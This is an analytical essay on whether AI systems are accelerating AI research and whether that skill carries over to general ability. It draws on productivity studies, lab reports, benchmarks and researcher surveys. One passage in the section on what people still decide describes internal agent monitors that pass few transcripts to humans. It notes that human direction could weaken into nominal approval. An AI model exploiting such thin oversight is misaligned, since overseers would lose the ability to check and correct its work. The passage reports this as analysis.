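Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in the Python language and applied it to more than 30 million commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. By their estimate, AI wrote 29% of the Python functions in the United States, and this raised output, measured in code contributions, by 3.6%. If all the AI-written code had been additional, output would have risen by about 41% (29/71). Most of it seems to have replaced code that people would otherwise have written. The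 tools were much weaker than those of 2026, and the programmers may have spent the time they saved on something that GitHub doesn't record.

More code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. It compared each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI at the time of adoption were using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of all three generations. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers can review before it joins the main code.

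| Activity | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%, and the effect grew to 140% and then 180% as developers added the newer tools, so the tools were clearly getting better. But releases rose by only 30% in all. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the changes and launch the product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which corresponds to ρ = 1 − 1/0.25 = −3 in the formula given earlier for chips and labour. If the two counted equally at some stage, even unlimited AI output would multiply that stage's output by only (½)^(−1/3) = 1.26. Commits and pull requests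 rose by more than that, probably because agents also took over some of the human work at those stages.

New apps appeared much faster on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four marketplaces in the study. The apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

This last step matters less for AI research. A laboratory can use a program that speeds up an experiment as soon as somebody writes it, without releasing it or attracting other users. Demirer and colleagues point out that their data exclude software that companies write for themselves, which includes most research code. The earlier steps still apply, because somebody has to decide whether the faster experiment's result is worth using.

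### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal records from a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, so the paper treats its results more as an upper bound than as an industry average.

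He and colleagues studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of this increase was due to AI. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same.

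The researchers found that output jumped by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then rose further as the developer used it more. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. AI probably raised output, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

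The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. However, none of these checks measures the value of the added code.

He and colleagues call the pattern consistent with a gain that compounds from use. If so, it compounds very weakly. In their baseline model, each doubling of the AI-written code a developer has accumulated goes with about 3% more pull requests. Each further 3% therefore takes twice as much code as the last, which looks more like a person learning to use a tool than a feedback loop that sustains itself. Between July 2025 and April 2026, average spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests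 per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

The company's reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Automated tools reviewed 84% of pull requests, up from about 19%. The share of changes with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests quality did not suddenly fall. Slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain, could take years to show.

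Human review has also become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change as well. When it applied this check to old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Automatic review could therefore ease the constraint, but it would have missed about two thirds of those bugs.

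### Whether the laboratories are moving faster

Anthropic's staff write eight times as much code, and in a survey of 130 of them the median respondent reported a fourfold gain in output. But in its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research as a whole, though the speed-up was significant (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). This is roughly in line with METR's November estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark gains, which METR attributes mostly to AI.

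A project from April 2026 helps explain the gap. Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude. The fixes therefore didn't bring the next model four years closer, and their value was whatever the company gained from having fewer errors.

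OpenAI's figures are just as inconclusive. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind figures like these. The company says agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but Ramez Naam, who had questioned METR's time horizons, looked at its data on real research tasks in September and saw no clear improvement. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the charts leave out uncertain cases. Researchers may also have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hold the success rate down, so the data fit slow progress about as well as progress that the success rate doesn't show.

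One reply to such evidence from people who expect acceleration is that the effects take time. A better method has to go through experiments, a full training run and testing before it appears in a released model, and agents only began to do hours of work by themselves in 2026. This reply is reasonable for now. If agents sped up research a lot in 2026, models released in 2027 should improve noticeably faster than earlier ones. The reply is weaker against Anthropic's own estimate, which is about the pace of research inside the company, so the delay before a release doesn't affect it.

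The other reply is that the problems are getting harder. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* gives the rule of thumb that raising a system's reliability from 90% to 99% takes ten times the computing power, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes ten times as much again. If AI doubles the research effort while each step becomes twice as hard, progress continues at the old pace, and nobody sees the slowdown that AI prevented. The essay adds that outsiders may not notice even a real acceleration, just as a person at the roadside can hardly tell whether a car is going 200 or 300 miles an hour.

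Both points may be true, but if harder problems absorb the whole gain, the loop is running and not accelerating.

A shortage of computing power may also be holding the laboratories back. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra for security reasons, and in the following week the number of processors assigned to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers used the freed processors for other models, which made up about 85% of the drop. They evidently had more experiments waiting than processors to run them. If so, agents that propose more experiments would mainly lengthen the queue.

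### Teams that use AI to improve their AI tools

Some small teams have built the kind of loop that Engelbart planned. *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) describes programmers who spend more time on the AI tools that do their work than on the work itself, and who use those tools to build better ones.

The entrepreneur Jesse Vincent built a tool called Superpowers, a collection of written "skills" that Claude follows to plan a project, find the cause of a fault or respond to criticism. One of the first skills was for writing new skills. When Vincent wants a new one, he describes it and Claude drafts it. Claude then invents a task that the skill should help with, and checks that an agent fails the task without the skill and succeeds with it.

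At Microsoft, Brian Krabach leads work on Amplifier, which turns a person's description of how to think through a task into a reusable tool. It also examines records of past sessions for places where users had to guide the assistant, so that they won't have to again. Many of the tools it has produced are meant to improve Amplifier itself. Paul Payne, another engineer on the team, calls the result "a type of exponential productivity".

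Newman knew of at least three teams working like this, and all reported that their productivity kept rising. None of the reports he quotes measures that increase, and METR's first trial showed that developers can believe AI has made them faster when it has slowed them down. It would help to know whether the twentieth tool took less time to build than the second, and whether it saved more.

Newman thinks something real is happening but lists several caveats. As far as he knew, the teams all worked on small, new projects, and the largest one the Amplifier team had reported was Amplifier itself. The teams chose tasks that suited their tools. They were also exceptional programmers, and such people have built remarkable things before. Instagram, for example, had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. Some teams spent thousands of dollars a day on AI, and people found the work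 exhausting because they had to keep changing how they did it.

These loops change instructions and scaffolds while the model stays the same, so they can run out of improvements, as the scaffold experiments did. A team may also end up mostly building tools for building tools. Liu Xiaopai, a Chinese programmer whom Newman also describes, avoids this by selling what he makes. He automates everything from naming a product to registering its web address, and reports more than a million dollars in yearly profit from one or two dozen products. That is impressive for someone working mostly alone, but it doesn't show that each round of automation made the next one easier.

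Newman's account dates from November 2025, before models could work alone for half a day. He thought the approach would matter most if the leading AI laboratories adopted it, but the few reports he had at the time suggested that they had not.

### What people still decide

AI systems do not yet set the research agenda, according to both Sarma and colleagues and the laboratories themselves. At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. People also help with much of the work between those decisions. Over six months, they had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

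OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. But planning would be a small part of the text even if agents made every important decision, because a decision to drop a line of research takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines.

Anthropic tested more directly how well Claude judges what to do next in a research project. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken what turned out to be a detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It judged the suggestion better in 51% of comparisons for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Since Anthropic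 picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. But all the models faced the same moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% suggests that the skill improves as models do, at least for small decisions within a project that somebody else chose.

Human direction can also weaken without disappearing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without such traces, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few very active people probably account for it. Among the heaviest users of automation,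 whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already lower than others', at about 50%, in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that one automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, not bad research, but with so few transcripts reaching a person, people see very little of what the agents do. The people in charge choose the goals and look at the results. If they also begin to approve results without reading them, as more reviewers did at the company that He and colleagues studied, they will nominally direct the work, but the agents will in effect decide which changes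 to keep.

### Measurements that would settle the size of the effect

Sarma and colleagues point out that the leading laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments AI directs, or how much of their models' improvement comes from ideas AI proposed. The last of these would be the most informative about compounding. A laboratory could list the changes that made a new model better than its predecessor, record who suggested and who tested each one, and estimate how much each contributed. If AI's part grew from one model to the next, that would be direct evidence of a strengthening loop, which AI's share of merged code can't provide.

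An experiment could measure how much a better model speeds up research. Few researchers would agree to work without AI, as METR found with developers, but a laboratory could give a new model to a random half of its teams a month before the others. Comparing the teams' results would help estimate how much each step in capability raises research productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues could only guess at. People who didn't know which teams had the new model would have to judge the results, since the amount of code or number of experiments may not reflect research progress.

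Laboratories could also repeat a fixed task, such as training a small model to a set standard, every six months and record the staff hours and computing power it takes. To separate AI's help from ordinary progress, some teams would have to use the previous year's AI tools.

Outsiders may soon be able to check such figures. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic plans to keep publishing its measurements and to let independent evaluators monitor key metrics. The evaluators will have access to internal systems and data comparable to what employees have, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI thinks companies should be required to track their progress publicly. Anthropic already uses an Epoch AI classification for the degree of automation, and OpenAI uses one for the type of research work. If both companies used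 both classifications and outside evaluators did the rating, their figures could be compared for the first time.

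## Whether skill at building AI spreads to general ability

Even if better measurements showed that each generation of AI systems was better at AI research than the last, the resulting system could still be good at little else. Each of AlphaGo Zero's improvements helped produce the next, but it only ever learned to play Go. People who expect AI that improves AI research to lead to general intelligence usually rely on one of three arguments. The first is that AI research may be so varied that a system able to do all of it must already have broad abilities. The second is that AI systems that are good enough at building AI may be able to make a system for any other job when someone needs it. The third is that the methods that make AI better at coding may also make it better at other work.

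### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI systems' "narrow" capability, which helps them find better algorithms, from their "broad" capability, which determines how much they add to economic output. Only the narrow capability feeds back into research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration doesn't include the broad one. AI research could therefore accelerate while AI systems became only slightly more useful for most other work.

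An agent might score 30% on each of five tests, in AI research, law, accounting, teaching and town planning, and then, after a round of improvement, score 60% in AI research and 33% in the rest. Its average would rise from 30% to 38%. If four of the five tests were about AI research, its average would rise to 55%, and the same agent would seem to be improving at nearly everything. The doubled score also doesn't mean that the agent is twice as good at AI research. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4.

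Acceleration in AI research could spread to other work even if better AI algorithms improved that work only slightly. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, and suppose that narrow capability equals A while broad capability equals A^0.1. Each time A doubles, narrow capability doubles and broad capability rises by only 7%. After ten doublings, narrow capability has grown about 1,000-fold and broad capability has only doubled. But broad capability's percentage growth rate is always a tenth of A's, so if A's growth rate rises, broad capability's does too.

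AI research can accelerate without other work accelerating too only if the link between algorithms and broad capability weakens as the algorithms improve. Suppose the feedback loops in AI research have a total strength of 1.2, above the threshold of 1, and each 1% rise in A weakens the link by 0.3%. The corresponding total for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the threshold, so growth in broad capability slows down even as AI research speeds up.

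Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if other kinds of work ran short of training data, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. But they call their clean division a strong simplification. They think acceleration might plausibly cover most tasks whose results are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and eventually spread to harder ones.

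### How varied AI research is

An AI researcher reads papers, does mathematics, writes code, plans experiments, decides which ones to run with the available computing power, and explains the results to colleagues. A system that did all of this as well as people do would probably have many of the skills needed for research in economics or engineering. It might not know how to teach a child to read or run a court trial, but its abilities would be far broader than a coding tool's.

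Agents do some research tasks much better than others. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports estimates OpenAI published in November 2026 of how often its agents complete research tasks without help. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models for users. From August to October, they completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

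These figures suggest that the agents can do more than program, since they did better at communication than at much of the software work. But the communication tasks may have been easier, because a summary of last week's experiments can still be useful if it contains a clumsy paragraph, while software that serves millions of users has to work. TechRadar adds that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments.

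The argument from variety also depends on the system doing all of the research. AI can help build better AI long before then, because people do the parts it can't, so faster AI research doesn't show that the system has become broad. Faster research does give developers a reason to make their agents broader, since OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

### Making a tool for each job

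Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence* describes how a collection of AI services could be as general as an all-purpose agent, even if no single service was. A service is a system that does a particular kind of task, such as translating text or designing circuits. If one of the services developed new services, the collection could take on any task for which people wanted a new system. Drexler starts with automated AI research and gets generality from what it builds, whereas I. J. Good started with a general machine and reasoned that it would build better ones.

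In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler applies this view to current AI development. He argues that it doesn't matter whether any single tool is general, because AI can also help coordinate the tools. Language models already do some of this when they interpret a request, choose a tool, use it and review the result. Once automated research can provide "focused tools on demand", he thinks it natural to call the whole resource artificial, general and intelligent. He admits that it doesn't look like the AGI people have been expecting.

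Drexler's account therefore depends on whether people can get new tools on demand. Anthropic has claimed that its Mythos 5 model, with only high-level human input, trained a model that was 100 times smaller than one recently published in *Science* and outperformed it. If the claim is true, an AI system has done much of the work of making a specialised scientific tool. But Anthropic made the claim before publishing the results, and the problem already had a published solution to compare against.

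Most jobs have no ready-made score for performance, and even in mathematics, AlphaEvolve's users spent months devising one. AI developers are investing heavily in specialised data and practice environments for particular industries, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Much of the effort in making a new tool therefore goes into working out what counts as doing the job well.

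That effort limits how much AI researchers can reduce the cost of a tool. Suppose a system for a new kind of work costs $10 million, with $4 million spent on AI research and $6 million on experts who write examples and mark answers. If AI makes the research ten times cheaper, the system still costs $6.4 million. To cut the cost much further, AI would also have to do the experts' work, which requires knowing something about the job.

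### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue against treating AI as something like a separate, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is minor. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

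Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, explains the difference with an example from law. Creating the next version of a language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. A feedback loop in AI research mainly speeds up invention. According to the review, they think much more innovation and diffusion must happen before AGI, and that both are slow because they depend on people and institutions.

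They describe this progress as a "ladder of generality". Each rung is a way of using computers that covers more kinds of task with less new effort for each one. For example, programmable computers removed the need to build a new machine for every calculation, and machine learning removed the need to write out every rule. On this view, language models that follow instructions are another rung, with an unknown number still to come. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan also emphasises a "big gap between models and products" and says that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

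Slow adoption would delay general ability if AI developers have to learn from their users. For example, how a law firm handles a difficult client may not be written down anywhere, and developers might discover that their system does it badly only when lawyers use it and complain. More experiments on the developers' own computers would not reveal this. The machine-tool makers Rosenberg described spent decades learning from their customers in much the same way.

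But diffusion also includes delays that don't affect what a system can do, such as when a law firm refuses to buy it. Developers don't have to wait for a whole profession to adopt their product, because they can pay some members of that profession to help train it.

Developers can train a model specifically for office work, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it to follow the templates that professionals use for slides, spreadsheets and documents. OpenAI also made a version for lawyers. By OpenAI's own figures, even the general version passed a test of legal work at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that adapting AI to office work takes more than inventing a better model, but it may not take as long as they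 expect.

### Whether ability at one task brings ability at others

If methods found by working on coding carried over to other fields, developers could skip much of this work. Humans are an encouraging precedent, because the same kind of brain can do astronomy, biochemistry and economics without having evolved a separate ability for each. An AI system that learned to do AI research might likewise need little more to do other sciences.

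Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank on a reasoning test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

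This correlation may not be evidence of transfer, because newer AI models tend to have more training and to be better at nearly everything. Children's height and vocabulary also rise together as they age, but growing taller doesn't teach a child words. Epoch AI itself warns that almost any two benchmarks will rank models similarly if the comparison includes models released years apart.

Researchers have also looked for a single dimension that explains as much of the difference between models as possible. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used five well-known benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten. Epoch AI used benchmarks created since 2023, and *CogBattery* (2026) gave models cognitive tasks with human results for comparison.

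| Source | Models | Share of the differences on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | all with at least 8 scores | about half |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | 39% |

The share of differences that the main dimension accounts for depends heavily on the choice of tests. Part of the variation in the table comes from the number of tests, since the minimum share is 20% for five completely unrelated tests but 10% for ten. Using similar tests also raises the share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Even among the benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores for writing code had almost no correlation with scores for difficult general knowledge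 (0.04), although this may rest on as few as five models.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because developers work on each one to meet customer demand. The third argument holds only if the real world is close to the deep one.

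Epoch AI's data also has a second, much smaller dimension. Models at one end of it were good at working as agents but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics without a separate investment. Epoch AI calls this only weak evidence for the contingent world, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. It is still especially relevant here because it concerns how a company's models did in other areas when the company concentrated on code.

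The other evidence is encouraging only about transfer between similar tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements carried over from Python to other programming languages, and newer models score higher on ARC-AGI-3's games, but programming and these games are both very different from law.

If the contingent world is the real one, developers have to pay for every gain in every field. AI could still become general that way if funding lasted. A loop in AI research would then help by making each gain cheaper, which is closer to Drexler's argument than to the argument from transfer.

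Composite scores can't settle whether skill at building AI spreads to general ability. The Epoch AI index combines 41 benchmarks by comparing their difficulty using models tested on several of them. In the factor analysis, about two thirds of the most heavily weighted benchmarks test programming or mathematics, so rapid progress in those two fields could look much like general progress.

### Office work and other uneven results

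OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can do long tasks on an ordinary computer, such as submitting an expenses claim or filling in a visa form. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI. Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent must pass all of them to complete the task in full. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks. The same model did all the engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' six-day research projects.

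Full completion is a harsh measure because an agent with an independent 94% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would finish only 19% of tasks. But Opus 4.8 had a partial score of only 54.8%, so it finished some tasks and did badly on many others, rather than making one small slip in each.

Later models have done better, and the best score has probably risen substantially since June, but the results aren't comparable enough to say exactly how much. Snorkel AI helped develop the benchmark, and a November 2026 copy of the leaderboard on its *OSWorld 2.0* page lists two results for Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting, 31.43% and 44.33%, without explaining the difference. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, warns that the June and August versions of the benchmark differ in their tasks and grading. Steel.dev also lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic had modified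 both the tasks and the grading for that run.

Performance is uneven within programming as well as between programming and other work. On other benchmarks Snorkel AI lists, the best agents complete 65.8% of one set of command-line software tasks, but only 16.6% of another set that requires changes across several files. They complete 15.8% of a set of financial modeling tasks and 46% of a set of legal tasks.

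A different test gives a much worse result for law. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, tested agents on long tasks in 11 fields, with a limit of eight hours each. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded at 12% of the tasks and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some models' overall scores, but SemiAnalysis did not name law among the fields where it blamed the filters. An agent's legal ability can look respectable or non-existent depending on the test, so one bad score is poor evidence that AI has failed to spread to a whole profession.

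Good scores in office work don't prove transfer either, because developers train for office work directly. Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained models for, and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. Outsiders can't do this well because they don't know what was in the training data. A laboratory could run a cleaner experiment by giving one copy of a model extra training on AI research alone, then comparing it with the original on legal, medical and office tasks. If the extra training improved its scores on those tasks, that would be direct evidence for the third argument.

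### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks progress with language models leads in the wrong direction. The French publication Alliancy quoted him in September 2026 as calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that an intelligent system needs a model of the world that lets it predict the results of its actions, and that learning to predict text doesn't provide one. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a different design built around such a model.

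If LeCun is right, making language models better at coding will never turn them into general intelligence, but they could still help researchers find a method that works. An agent that can write experimental code can do so for LeCun's design as well as for another language model. His objection is therefore much weaker against using present systems to build something else than against reaching AGI by improving them.

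If researchers already have the right idea for building general intelligence and need thousands of experiments to make it work, fast coding agents could save years. If nobody has had the idea yet, the agents may add little. A new approach often performs worse than a mature one at first, and an agent that keeps only what scores best would drop it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up on good ideas this way after small tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a search can be designed to tolerate setbacks, but someone still has to decide for how long.

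Better tools could even delay a switch to another method. If coding agents keep making language models cheaper and more profitable, companies will have less reason to spend scarce processors on an alternative. Whether the switch is delayed depends on what people choose to fund.

### Whether a collection of tools counts as general intelligence

Suppose people direct a large collection of AI tools that together can do most intellectual work. Whether this is AGI depends on the definition.

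| Definition | Does the collection count? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | No, as long as it depends on human direction |
| Ability to do, or learn to do, most intellectual work at about human level | Yes, if the tools supply the ability |
| Morris and colleagues' "Competent AGI": at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Yes, if the collection counts as one system and the tools supply the skill |
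| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: a wide enough range of topics and tasks | Yes, since they thought single models qualified in 2023 |
| Drexler: focused tools on demand | Yes, once automated research can provide them |

The condition about who supplies the skill matters because any set of tools looks general when capable people use it. A library, a calculator and a telephone can help a team of experts with almost any problem. Morris and colleagues allow for this by putting human-in-the-loop computing at their "No AI" level.

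Changing the users can show whether the skill lies in the tools or in the people using them. If intelligent adults with no legal training can describe what they want and get competent legal work, the tools have the legal skill, and the users are only choosing the goal. If only lawyers can get good results, because they know which documents to ask for and which answers to reject, the lawyers are supplying part of the skill. For the collection of tools to have general ability, the same test would have to succeed in most other fields, including some for which the collection had to make a new tool. Most of the benchmarks above resemble this test in that the agent works without an expert correcting it, but experts wrote the tasks and decided what a good answer was.

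## What experts expect, and how far to trust them

Laboratories have published few of the measurements that would show where AI research is heading, so many people turn to surveys of AI researchers. Survey estimates for human-level AI range from the 2040s to the 2090s, and one prominent forecaster expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Some of this disagreement is real, but much of it comes from differences in the questions asked.

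### Whether AI research would speed itself up

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process sustains itself and no longer needs human intervention. Because this definition requires both compounding improvement and the end of human direction, someone who expects improvements to compound while people stay in charge has no clear way to answer.

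According to the paper, all but two of the 25 interviewees were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, or at least speculating about one, as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research. The two exceptions disliked the term. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) puts this more strongly, reporting that all but two said automating AI research could lead to an explosion. In a separate count, only two people clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But 16 of the 25 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, and 11 mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Most of the group seem to have thought an explosion possible without being convinced that it would happen.

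Fifteen of the researchers distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study went wrong at this the following year.

The interviews are better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found some by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement", others at workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. A researcher who dismisses the idea is less likely to write such a paper or spend an hour discussing it.

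AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) covers a broader group, people who had published at two major machine-learning conferences. They judged an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, and 54% put the chance at about even or better, compared with 51% in 2016. Because the argument assumes AI that already does nearly all the work, the answers don't show what researchers expected from tools that do half of it.

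*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) goes further, arguing that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern deep learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They think preliminary evidence suggests that this automation could set off an intelligence explosion, but say that the gains have not yet reached the threshold for one, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

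Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research in three areas of AI and ignore possible shortages of chips or data. In their calculation, software quality takes 4.5 months to double at first, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months.

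The estimates behind this are shaky. In two of the three areas, the range of plausible values includes some at which progress would slow down instead. The average values also imply that doubling research effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd, because extra researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work. Chan and colleagues mention a likely reason, which is that computing power grew quickly during the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips.

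They also cite an extrapolation of METR's time horizons, which suggests that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Even if the horizon doubles every four and a half months, which is slower than the fastest version of the trend, it would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to about 1,000 hours by June 2028, or six months of full-time work. But METR's tasks are much better specified than most research projects.

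Chan and colleagues are more cautious about generality. They write that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, and that progress in subjects like biology may have to wait for real-world feedback, which is slower and more expensive.

### Whether current methods are enough

Sceptics often cite a survey by AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers, which accompanied a panel report in March 2025. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 475 people responded, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. Asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, 76% said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the panel's 24 researchers saw in existing systems, including poor long-term planning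 and an inability to keep learning.

This question is about generality, and respondents were clearly sceptical, but it covers only scaling. A respondent who thinks AGI needs a new idea could still expect coding agents to help researchers find and test it, as they could for LeCun's alternative to language models. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Since early 2025, developers have relied much more heavily on reinforcement learning, which one respondent might call scaling and another a new method.

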